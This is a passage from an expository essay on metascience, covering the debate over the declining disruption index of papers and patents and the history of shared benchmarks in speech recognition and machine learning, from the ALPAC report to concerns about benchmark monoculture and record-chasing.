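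Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, computed the index for about 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010 and 3.9 million US patents, using citations from the five years after publication. Some of the scores agree with common opinion. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, since people who cited it had little reason to cite the triple-helix model it displaced. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, since it applied an earlier theorem that people went on citing. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on viruses scores −0.55, which is harder to reconcile with common opinion. The paper helped to show that some viruses copy their RNA into DNA, which upset the common assumption that genetic information passes only from DNA to RNA.

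Between 1945 and 2010, the average index fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. For patents on drugs and medical technology, it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. The decline also appeared in papers from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* and in work that won Nobel Prizes, so an increase in poor papers can't be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues also found that the vocabulary of titles became less varied, and that verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "enhance". The evidence from vocabulary is weaker than it looks, because the ratio of different words to total words normally falls as the amount of text grows.

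The study also found that the number of highly disruptive papers published each year hardly changed, which complicates the gloomy reading. Suppose a field publishes 100 such papers among 1,000 in one year, and 100 among 10,000 decades later. The share has dropped from 10% to 1%, but the field still produces 100 a year. The drop would be bad news for a funder who pays for ten times as many papers, but it wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether breakthroughs still happen.

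Park and colleagues attributed the decline partly to researchers drawing on a narrower range of earlier work. Over the decades, researchers cited a less varied set of papers, older papers and more of their own papers, and all three habits were associated with lower scores.

### Papers without references

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) report that a bug in the plotting software had removed the bar for the highest scores from the published histograms. The missing bars represented 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents that scored exactly 1, although Park and colleagues had included them in the averages.

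A paper with no references scores $D = F/F = 1$ even if only one later paper cites it, because $B$ and $R$ are zero when there are no references for later papers to cite. Holst and colleagues examined SciSciNet, an open database with almost 40 million suitable papers, and found that 97% of the papers scoring 1 had no recorded references. They then randomly drew 100 of these papers, and 100 patents that also scored 1 with no recorded references, and checked the originals. They found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work, which the databases had failed to record.

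Such gaps were more common in older records, which is enough to make the average score decline. Suppose 30% of the entries from an early year and 3% of the entries from a recent year lack recorded references and so score 1, while all other papers average 0.02 in both years. The overall average falls from 0.31 to 0.05 without any change in how scientists work. When Holst and colleagues removed the entries that scored 1, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank.

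They also explained why an earlier check had missed the problem. Park and colleagues had compared the real citation network with randomly shuffled versions that kept each paper's number of references. A paper with no references still has none after the shuffle and still scores 1, so the shuffled networks show much the same decline as the real one.

The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics' data were worse than their own. They report that works without references are nearly three times as common in SciSciNet as in Web of Science, the commercial database they had used. They matched most of these SciSciNet works to another database and found that about a fifth of those matched were not research. Among them were editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Web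 of Science included 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked by hand, and it had references for 45 of those 48. Park and colleagues also note that some research has no references, such as the 1935 paper on quantum entanglement by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen.

Park and colleagues then ran the critics' statistical model, which treats works without references as a separate group, on the Web of Science papers. The predicted index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They describe this drop as equal to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

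A fall of 0.082 means that some of the decline remains, but it is small beside the falls of 0.36 and 0.48 in the original charts for the physical and social sciences. The comparison is rough, because the smaller figure covers all fields together and includes other adjustments, but it suggests that about four-fifths of the drop has gone. The comparison with Nobel winners makes the remaining fall look bigger than it is, because most papers have very similar scores. By Park and colleagues' own calculation, a gain of 0.082 lifts a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile.

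### Citation inflation

Another objection would apply even if every reference list in the database were complete. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, rearranged the index as

$$D = \frac{(F-B)/(F+B)}{1 + R/(F+B)}.$$

The top of this fraction always lies between −1 and 1, but the bottom can grow without limit. Suppose the paper with $F = 6$ and $B = 3$ also cited a famous article that 90 other papers cite. $R$ would rise from 1 to 91, and $D$ would drop from 0.3 to 3/100, or 0.03, even though $F$ and $B$, which count the nine papers that cite the work, would not change.

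Petersen and colleagues found that the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s, and in *Nature* alone the average rose from 7 in 1970 to 51 in 2020. Because the number of papers has also grown, the total number of citations doubles about every 14 years. When they simulated citation networks without this inflation, the disruption index stayed stable.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, added a test on real articles. Between 2011 and 2015, the journal *PNAS* published some articles in a longer online format. These differed from its ordinary articles in little except length, and so had more references. The researchers present this comparison as further evidence that longer reference lists lower the index. They also analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for changes in citation practice,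 and found a slight rise in disruption after 2005. They published the work in the *Journal of Informetrics* in 2025.

The original authors and two colleagues responded in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of the literature. They point out that the steepest part of the decline came before 1995. They add that Petersen and colleagues left out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which may have removed some of the most disruptive work. Park and colleagues had also tried a version of the index without $R$, and it still fell in the real networks but stayed flat in the shuffled ones.

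Removing $R$ does not remove every change in citing habits. Self-citation has become more common, and researchers who cite their own earlier paper will probably cite some of that paper's references too, which raises $B$. Park and colleagues count the rise in self-citation as a sign that scientists are drawing on narrower knowledge, whereas Petersen and colleagues see it as a change in citing habits that distorts the measurement. Citation data alone cannot settle this disagreement, because $B$ would rise in either case.

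Electronic patent records begin in 1976, so early patents in the data are missing their references to older patents and look more disruptive than they were. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) concludes that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology.

### The dispute in 2026

*Nature* published the criticism on 12 August 2026, almost three years after Holst and colleagues submitted it. The preprint's title described the faulty entries as "the hidden drivers" of the decline, while the published title has the milder claim that they "can partially drive" it. Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) replied in the journal on the same day.

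VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, while INSEAD, Park's business school, announced that his team had refuted the criticism. The Economist reported that the two sides also disagree about data. Web of Science is not open to everyone, and Holst says his team still managed to reconstruct the original analysis, while Funk says they did so improperly. Vincent Ginis, who led the critical team, argues only that the 2023 study is not a reliable basis for a verdict, and does not conclude that science has become more groundbreaking.

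Park and his co-authors now base their case largely on how many other studies have found a decline. Their inventory with Wu lists 105 studies, most of which found one. That number overstates the support, because most of the studies apply some version of the same index to overlapping databases and would share its faults. A few don't use citations. They measure how much new products, recordings or pictures differ from earlier ones, and report declines for car models, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. These results avoid the objections about reference lists, but their subjects are far from science. Patents are closer, and an analysis of the wording of US patents found that disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. The inventory also lists exceptions. In artificial intelligence, Tang and colleagues found that papers became more disruptive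 after 2014, although Cao and Cai found a decline in AI patents.

Some critics doubt that the index measures disruption at all, which is a problem of construct validity. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, re-examined data from a study in *Science* that had used the index to compare countries. Iraq came first, with 57.5% of its papers scoring above zero, followed by Nigeria with 56%. India had 34.3% and China 26.9%. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that scientists in small research systems may simply replace internationally known references with local ones. They also point out that a paper can get a high score from only three later papers. If two cite it without citing its references and the third cites both, it scores 0.33, which is higher than the example above.

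The index may still be informative in large samples from similar sources, and Park and colleagues cite studies in which it agreed with experts' judgements. But even a perfect measure of disruption would not measure progress in Lakatos's sense. Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune was a major success for Newton's programme, but astronomers who cited it would have had good reason to keep citing Newtonian theory, so the prediction would probably have counted as consolidation.

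### Turnover in large fields

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans asked whether a field's most-cited papers change more slowly as the field grows. They used 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and compared years when a subject was small with years when it was large. If more papers brought faster progress, new papers should replace old ones among the most cited sooner in large fields.

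"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" (Chu and Evans, 2021) reports that citations become more concentrated on the top papers as a field grows. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers collected about 9% of the citations when the field published around 10,000 papers a year, and about 17% when it published 100,000. In large fields, the most-cited papers tended to keep their places from year to year, while citations to other papers faded. Few new papers reached the top, and those that did rarely got there by gradually gathering readers.

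Chu and Evans attribute this to researchers' limited time to read. A researcher who reads 200 papers a year covers 20% of a field that publishes 1,000 and 0.2% of a field that publishes 100,000. Overloaded readers and reviewers classify a new paper by how it relates to works they already know, so authors cite those works, and unfamiliar ideas are less likely to be considered.

Chu and Evans also found that fewer new papers in large fields were disruptive, but they used the same index, and Petersen and colleagues' objection to it is especially serious here because $R$ grows with the number of papers in a field. The stability of the most-cited list is better evidence because it doesn't depend on $R$. Park and colleagues found that papers were somewhat more disruptive in fields with a larger stock of earlier work, though patents were less disruptive. This makes it doubtful that size alone slows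 a field down.

A healthy field can also have a stable list of famous papers. Biologists will go on citing a good method for as long as they use it, and a field that has found a sound theory has no reason to replace it every decade. The study does show crowding, since each new paper has a smaller chance of being noticed. Lakatos, who wanted competition to start as early as possible, would have worried about this whether or not the dominant theory was correct.

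### AI tools and the breadth of science

Artificial intelligence could relieve this crowding by opening new questions, or make it worse by drawing researchers to the questions that the tools handle well. Evans, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li investigated this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI methods, and checked its choices against experts' labels.

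Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations, and began to lead projects 1.4 years earlier. To measure breadth, the team represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and compared how much of the space different samples covered. AI use was associated with a 4.6% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement among scientists with one another's work. Research became more concentrated in areas already rich in data, much as machine learning researchers concentrate on a few datasets.

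The individual advantage and the collective loss can occur together, because if a hundred chemists each move to a topic with plentiful data, each may publish more while the group covers less. But the study compares scientists who chose to use AI with scientists who did not. Those with more money, students and data are probably more likely to adopt new tools, and they would have published more anyway. The narrowing is also small, and not all the evidence supports it. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that linked the use of AI to more disruption and novelty, especially in the natural sciences and engineering.

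Méndez Isla and colleagues counted methods instead of topics, using 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 that mention at least one of 255 machine learning techniques. In health and the social sciences, techniques that predict well but are hard to interpret have been displacing techniques that show how one variable depends on another. The same change could be an advance by Douglas's practical standard but would give Dellsén, who values understanding, more reason to worry.

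### Staying with a topic or leaving it

Researchers date an abrupt change of direction in machine learning to December 2012, when a team presented AlexNet, a neural network whose low error rate on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet was a breakthrough. Over the next few years, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, displaced much of the field's older statistical work. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) studied how this affected people who had built careers on the older methods.

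One study followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers there until 2022. A language model scored how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. The study measured a paper's impact by its citation rank among papers at the same conference in the same year, also from 0 to 100. It then compared each researcher's results in different years, allowing for changes in co-authors and for general trends.

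After 2013, a researcher whose new work was ten points closer to their old work published about 0.28 more papers a year, but those papers ranked about 1.8 points lower in citations. This citation difference was close to zero until 2015 and grew in the years after. The researchers who had published most were the slowest to move, perhaps because they had the most output to lose.

People who stay with a declining topic might lose citations only because fewer colleagues work on it. Bao and colleagues compared papers on the same topic in the same year and found that this explained about a fifth of the citation penalty. The evidence for a penalty was weaker in a stricter comparison, which matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013. Those who stayed closer to their earlier work published about 0.84 more papers a year, and their citation rank was only one point lower, a difference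 that could easily be due to chance. If we multiply a researcher's papers by their citation rank, those who persisted score higher. So the same data support staying or leaving, depending on how much we value a paper compared with a citation.

Citation rank also depends on what other researchers at these conferences chose to cite, and after 2013 they increasingly cited deep learning. Deep learning went on to succeed, so in this case the popular choice looks right in hindsight. A similar study in the 1970s would probably have found a penalty for staying with neural networks, even though that choice also looks right in hindsight.

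## How shared tests came to govern language technology

AlexNet changed so many careers after 2012 because machine learning researchers had already agreed to settle arguments by comparing scores on shared tests. That agreement began about 25 years earlier in speech recognition, after an influential critic had persuaded many funders that work on speech and translation was a waste of money.

### The ALPAC report

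For about a decade from the mid-1950s, the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for research on machine translation, mostly from Russian. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to advise the agencies.

The committee first decided what would justify the funding. An agency might support research because it was intellectually challenging and relevant to the agency's work, or because it promised early savings or better performance. The agencies had paid for machine translation mainly for practical reasons, so the committee compared it with human translation.

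The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its program's output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary ones. The Air Force's system took 109 days on average to deliver a document, while outside contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words.

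The committee also cited an experiment in which people who read uncorrected machine translations of Russian physics texts were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After an editor had corrected the output, the gaps were still 11% and 13%. Russian has a single word for "onion" and "bow", and one program that could not resolve the ambiguity listed "onion/bow" among the seeds that scientists had sent into space.

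ALPAC concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". This was a well-founded judgment of the technology of 1965, because the alternative, human translation, already existed at a known price. People judging a field rarely have such a comparison. The conclusion was much weaker evidence about what other methods might achieve later. Pierce wanted long-term work to continue, and proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers.

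Funders acted mainly on the negative findings. The linguist Mark Liberman, who once worked at Bell Laboratories, says that the report persuaded the government to stop funding machine translation (Liberman, 2010, in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of a speech researcher). Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, could list only a few remaining American projects. Hutchins (1996) notes that most funded research on language processing had been machine translation, so the cuts affected the wider field.

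### Pierce's attack on speech recognition

In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, Pierce wrote that speech recognition attracted money in much the same way as schemes for turning water into gasoline. He accused researchers of behaving like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", who built elaborate systems that did little or failed for obscure reasons. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment", because nobody learned anything definite from the failures that the next team could build on.

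He also argued on scientific grounds that a machine able to transcribe any speech would need roughly a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. People do not hear every word distinctly, but guess much of what others say from their knowledge of the language and the subject. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises Pierce's example of a noisy train, where a native speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Like many leaders of American engineering after the war, Pierce thought scientific understanding had to come first.

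Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research for several years, according to Furui. Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report. In the decade or so after 1972, most other American companies and universities either left the field or worked on very limited problems, such as recognising isolated words from a small vocabulary spoken by one known speaker. The main exception was IBM, where Frederick Jelinek's group worked on general dictation.

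The effect of Pierce's letter is easiest to establish at Bell Laboratories, where he was a senior executive. Elsewhere, poor results alone might have discouraged funders. Funding also didn't stop entirely, since DARPA, then called ARPA, set up a speech project in 1971 (Jelinek, 2009, in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*). The project relied on hand-written rules and ended in the mid-1970s, and little money followed until 1986.

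### The common task method

In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, had a small budget for speech recognition and a sceptical audience. He proposed a contest whose results would show at once what the agency was getting for its money (Koch and Peterson, 2024, in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*). His colleague Charles Wayne started a new speech programme in 1986 and organised the first contest the following year. The common task method works as follows:

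1. A sponsor chooses a task, such as transcribing spoken questions, and divides it into pieces that researchers can manage.
2. It gives every team the same training data.
3. It fixes in advance a score that a computer can calculate.
4. Each team builds a system and runs it on test data that nobody on the team has seen.
5. The sponsor compares the scores, and every team explains its method to the others.
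6. The teams repeat the exercise with improved systems, often on a harder version of the task.

This procedure answered Pierce's complaint about experience and experiment. If one system transcribes more words correctly than another on the same recordings, other teams can check the difference and try to explain it. Liberman calls the procedure almost immune to "glamour and deceit", which Pierce had said kept the field funded.

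The score was crude because it gave a date no more weight than a preposition. Jelinek reproduces some of the naval queries that researchers used as test material, including "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" A program that transcribes the date as "May 1st" gets seven of the eight words right, or 87.5%, but will retrieve the wrong answer. A program that transcribes the query as "How many ships was at Galveston May 3rd?" scores only 75% but would serve the user well. Such mismatches only partly cancel out over thousands of sentences.

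Many researchers disliked the frequent tests and complained that they felt as if they were back in kindergarten. Liberman lists the advantages that won them over. Newcomers could join without first defining a problem and collecting data, and everyone in the field had the same goals. Above all, scores rose a little every year, which helped sponsors justify steady funding for decades before there was a profitable product. DARPA extended the method to document search, summarisation and translation, and researchers began to use it even when no funder required them to.

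The practice also came from outside DARPA. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, describes how a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for machine learning researchers, who had lacked good benchmarks.

### Why statistical systems beat hand-written rules

Two teams entered the 1987 contest. Carnegie Mellon University used a rule-based system, and the company BBN used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats speech as sounds produced by a sequence of hidden states. According to Koch and Peterson, the statistical system won by a small margin, to everyone's surprise. Five more teams joined in 1988, and the statistical system won easily, which made its success harder to attribute to the skill of one team.

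Jelinek's group at IBM had worked in a similar way since the 1970s. A statistical recogniser hears a sound $A$ and looks for the word sequence $W$ that is most probable given that sound:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; P(A \mid W)\,P(W).$$

The first factor is the probability that someone saying $W$ would produce the sound $A$. The second is the probability of the words themselves, which the program estimates by counting word sequences in a large collection of text. "The mail has come" and "the male has come" sound identical, so the first factor is the same for both. If "the mail has" occurs 200 times in the collection and "the male has" occurs 10 times, the program rates "mail" about twenty times as likely, without using any information about what the words mean.

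Many linguists thought this approach hopeless. Noam Chomsky had argued in 1957 that a statistical model must treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order as equally remote from English, since nobody had ever said either. By the late 1970s, prejudice against statistical methods was strong enough that Kenneth Church, later a leading advocate of them, could quote a professor's view that anyone who needed to count higher than one had made a mistake. Chomsky's argument holds only for models that give every unseen sentence the same probability. In 2000 Fernando Pereira built a model that learned which kinds of word tend to follow each other, and it rated Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one.

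The common task method suited the statistical approach in several ways. The sponsor supplied the training data that a statistical program needed, while the author of a rule-based system had to read the data and think of new rules. An automatic score let a team try a hundred settings overnight and keep the best. Real recordings are full of hesitations and ambiguous sounds, which a statistical program can handle by weighing probabilities but which may not fit any rule. Hidden Markov models, which dated from the 1960s, improved whenever computers became faster or somebody collected more text.

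The score also didn't measure the main attraction of rules, which is that a person can read them as claims about language. Theory-minded linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering", and by their own standard they had a point, because the BBN system did nothing to explain why English speakers accept one sentence and reject another. The contests showed which approach transcribed speech better, but not which taught researchers more about language.

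Pierce had been wrong to think that the science had to come before the engineering. In 2010, Liberman wrote that speech recognition and machine translation worked well enough for many applications, after decades of small improvements and no major breakthrough. He thought the engineering would now help the science, since linguists could use the new tools to study speech and text on a larger scale than anyone had managed before.

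### From many methods to one

The sociologists of science Bernard Koch and David Peterson argue that benchmarking rescued artificial intelligence research and later narrowed it. They interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA and NIST staff who had introduced the contests, and read the archives of early AI researchers. They also counted the papers on five families of methods among 90,000 published at 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018.

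Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways a field can evaluate its work. In organic evaluation, researchers gradually decide what matters through peer review, citation and use, and weigh several qualities at once, such as accuracy, simplicity and explanatory power. In formal evaluation, a central body chooses one or two qualities and measures them. Most sciences use organic evaluation for basic research and formal evaluation for applications such as drug trials.

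On their account, neither worked in AI before the mid-1980s. The field's leaders disagreed about whether a good theory should resemble logic, the mind or the brain, and their computers were too weak to test these ideas on realistic problems. DARPA gave large grants to a few universities with almost no conditions. An official history describes programme managers who lacked the expertise to judge the research and instead watched how nervous a speaker seemed and how the other grantees reacted. Counting correct words was a great improvement on this way of judging research.

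For the next 25 years, researchers could use any method that scored well on benchmarks, and several families of methods had comparable scores. Reviewers still cared about theory, and papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data also got credit. Tables with one accuracy figure per system have since largely replaced these graphs.

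AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below that of its nearest competitor. Its design resembled a 1989 network's, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000, and its builders trained it on graphics processors. From 2013 the number of papers on neural networks rose steeply, while the number on other families of methods stayed flat even as the field grew fast. Koch and Peterson call this a monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. If a paper needs a record score to get published, the safest plan is to slightly change the model that holds the current record.

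Benchmarks were in use for 25 years before the field narrowed, which suggests that they did not cause the narrowing on their own. Koch and Peterson accept this and give equal weight to technology and money. Deep learning made better use of graphics processors and huge datasets than other methods could, and by 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI research, compared with about $6 billion from the US government. A later version of the work, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, argues that benchmarking and deep learning reinforce each other. The tests reward accuracy, which large networks are best at, and the networks are so hard to interpret that researchers have little except the tests to judge them by.

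Koch and Peterson's counts of papers cannot show whether researchers converged because of pressure to publish or because deep learning was better. Counts of papers on the ether would also show a collapse after 1905, but a physicist would not attribute it to publishing pressure. The counts also group all deep learning together, although it includes very different designs.

Benchmarks can also help an unfashionable method. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions, Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on a well-known benchmark changed people's minds. This is one participant's recollection, but it fits the record. Most researchers had turned away from neural networks by the early 2000s, and a contest score brought them back. Peer reviewers who already doubted the approach would probably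 have taken longer to accept it.

### A few datasets from a few institutions

Whoever writes the test also influences what the field works on. DARPA chose the first tasks, and universities and companies later took over much of that role. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how far researchers had come to rely on the same few tests. It analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, using Papers With Code, a public catalogue of which papers used which datasets.

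For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for inequality of income. If a task has $n$ datasets, and papers have used dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, with an average of $\bar{x}$, the coefficient with a correction for small samples is

$$G = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

The Gini coefficient, $G$, is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose a task has five datasets and 100 recorded uses. If one dataset accounts for 68 of them and the other four for 8 each, $G$ is 0.60. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60, and $G$ had risen by about 0.11 since 2015, adjusted for each task's size and age.

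Researchers also often used datasets created for other tasks. In more than half of the tasks, at least 57.8% of papers did so. In image generation, only 7.5% of papers used a dataset made for that task. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of all recorded uses.

NLP was a partial exception. In the typical NLP task, only 27.4% of papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks, compared with 71.9% in computer vision. Dataset use also became concentrated more slowly in NLP, and in some versions of the statistical model the concentration didn't grow at all. Koch and colleagues suggest that this may be because text is easier to collect and label. Complaints about machine learning as a whole therefore don't necessarily apply to language research.

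Concentration can have innocent explanations, since good datasets are expensive and a benchmark becomes useful only when many people have tried it. The study measured how exposed the field is to distorted progress and wasted money. In an interview with AIhub, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch said that it had not examined whether concentration actually causes either.

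The companies that now build the most capable models also choose which scores to advertise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) studied the benchmarks they highlight and found that many are presented as measuring progress towards general intelligence, with construct validity played down, although they mostly test science and mathematics. DARPA's choice of tasks reflected military interests, but its managers were buying the systems and had some reason to want an honest score, whereas a company that reports its own results is trying to sell its models.

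### Whether concentration does harm

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher made a general argument for variety when he asked how a community should divide its work between rival approaches. A community can do better by splitting up, as the ten groups in the discussion of Lakatos's missing time limit showed, but no single scientist has an obvious reason to back the weaker approach. Kitcher suggested that ambition can supply one, because a scientist who wants the credit for a discovery has a reason to join the less crowded approach.

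If all ten groups follow the stronger programme, they have a joint 72% chance of success, so each has a 7.2% chance of getting the credit. If two switch to the weaker programme, each of those two has a 10% chance and each of the remaining eight has an 8.75% chance, ignoring cases where both programmes succeed. Selfish groups would therefore divide themselves between the two programmes, which also suits the community.

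Kitcher's mechanism works if the credit goes to whoever eventually solves the problem, but when researchers need a record score to publish, it goes to whoever is ahead this year. A group whose unusual method reaches 80% on the invented film-review test, where the record is 88.4%, gets no credit, however promising the method is. Its members may run out of money before they can beat the record. Benchmarking can thus remove the incentive to diversify, though this depends on how strictly reviewers insist on records.

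Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, showed in 2007 and 2010 that a community can also settle on an answer too early because its members communicate too well. In his computer model, scientists choose between an established treatment and a new one that is slightly better. In each round they use whichever they think is better, see their own results and those of their contacts, and update their beliefs using the rules of probability. If everyone comes to think the new treatment is worse, nobody tries it again, so no further evidence can correct the mistake.

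Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one 55%. A doctor who tries the new one on ten patients has about one chance in four of seeing four or fewer recoveries. If the whole community hears of this result at once, everyone may give up the better treatment, but if only two neighbours hear of it, others will go on testing. Zollman found that sparsely connected communities took longer to agree but were right more often. One of his examples was the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers dropped it after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, but research in the 1980s showed it was correct.

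Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how general the effect is in their 2017 paper *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* They varied the number of scientists, the size of each experiment and the difference between the treatments. Sparse communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small experiments and nearly equal treatments. In other cases, well-connected communities were about as reliable and reached agreement faster.

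Benchmarking makes it easy to tell which system is better now, because thousands of researchers run large tests and can measure a gap of two percentage points within days. For that question, the result by Rosenstock and colleagues is reassuring. But the models behind that result give each option a fixed quality that scientists gradually discover, whereas a method in machine learning gets better as people work on it. Neural networks scored poorly in 2000 partly because nobody had enough data or fast enough processors. Whether a neglected method would do well after ten years of investment is a hard problem with very few trials, and an early consensus is more dangerous for that question.

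The statistician David Donoho defends shared tests, but one of his examples supports this worry. He argues that another kind of network, easier to explain mathematically and needing much less computation, could have matched AlexNet's improvement in 2012. Nobody entered one, AlexNet won, and the investment went to its successors. If Donoho is right, a contest can choose between the methods people enter, but chance differences in who enters may then have a large effect on which methods get investment.

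So far the field has done extremely well by concentrating its efforts, and benchmarks already dominated it when researchers were keeping neural networks alive before 2012. But we can't tell from this how the neglected methods would have done with comparable support. Koch and Peterson say that nobody can determine whether monocultures are better or worse than basic research at producing knowledge. That may be too pessimistic, since a funder could support a few unfashionable methods for a decade and compare the results. The drawbacks they list are more tangible, including heavy use of electricity and models that nobody can interpret.

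### The defence from easy reproducibility

Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes the field's speed to researchers publishing their data, publishing code that anyone can rerun, and competing on tasks with a public score. These practices are old, but online services have made them nearly effortless since about 2010. A researcher who hears of a new result can rerun the experiment within minutes, change one part, and see whether the score improves. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility.

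He thinks that deep learning benefited from these practices and that another technique could have done so in its place. His evidence is that contests had already driven large improvements in face, fingerprint, voice and text recognition for decades, with quite different techniques. He also claims that progress is noticeably slower in fields that have adopted only two of the practices.

Recht, the textbook's co-author, has also defended competitive testing on shared data as what drives progress in machine learning. Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because by the usual rules of statistics they should not have worked. Koch told AIhub that benchmarks have a more practical appeal, because perhaps five graduate students can judge a technical paper in detail, but anybody can see that it has beaten the record.

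The argument is strong on the soundness of results. Psychologists needed a large project to learn how few of their findings replicated, whereas a machine learning team can often check a rival's claim the same afternoon. It is less clear how much of the speed comes from sharing, since Donoho also mentions thousands of highly paid recruits and billions of dollars' worth of computing. Biologists have run an open contest to predict the shapes of proteins since 1994, with shared data and an agreed score, but progress was slow for long periods until Google's DeepMind entered with new methods and ample resources. The contest made DeepMind's improvement obvious, but more than twenty years of fair comparison had not been enough to produce it.

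Being easy to reproduce does not show that an experiment has the right goal. Many teams can rerun an experiment exactly and then improve on its score without anyone asking whether the test resembles the work people want the system to do.

### The costs of chasing records

Church, who had helped statistical methods win in the 1980s and 1990s, became one of the sharpest critics of what followed. In 2017 he complained that publications were reporting better and better numbers with less and less insight. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, use "SOTA-chasing" for papers that report a record score but contribute little of lasting value. Pierce had accused researchers of nearly the opposite, telling stories and measuring nothing, but both men wanted each project to produce knowledge that others could use.

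The first problem is wasted opportunity. Church and Kordoni describe a 2019 contest in answering questions about texts, whose organisers had collected 18 datasets, six each for training, tuning and the final test. Some questions were written by experts and others by paid volunteers, and the texts came from Wikipedia or elsewhere. The organisers could have trained and tested on different combinations to learn when a skill carries over from one kind of question to another, but instead they published a ranking and congratulated the winners.

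They also think that record-chasing drives out researchers from neighbouring disciplines. Linguists, dictionary-makers and psychologists used to attend the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and many no longer feel welcome. Some reviewers have suggested that WordNet and FrameNet, large hand-built databases of word meanings, are irrelevant now that BERT, a neural language model from 2018, works so well. At the association's 2021 conference, 32 area chairs handled submissions in machine learning, and five handled linguistic theory and psycholinguistics combined. These numbers mostly reflect how many papers people submit in each area, so they are evidence of where interest lies but not that anyone was pushed out. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, go further and argue that the tables of scores in record-chasing papers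 are irrelevant to knowledge about language.

Finally, Church and Kordoni feared that claims of superhuman scores would raise expectations that nobody could meet, and that funders would abandon the field as they had after the ALPAC report. Funders have stayed because the systems improved quickly, which weakens this warning but not the complaint about insight.

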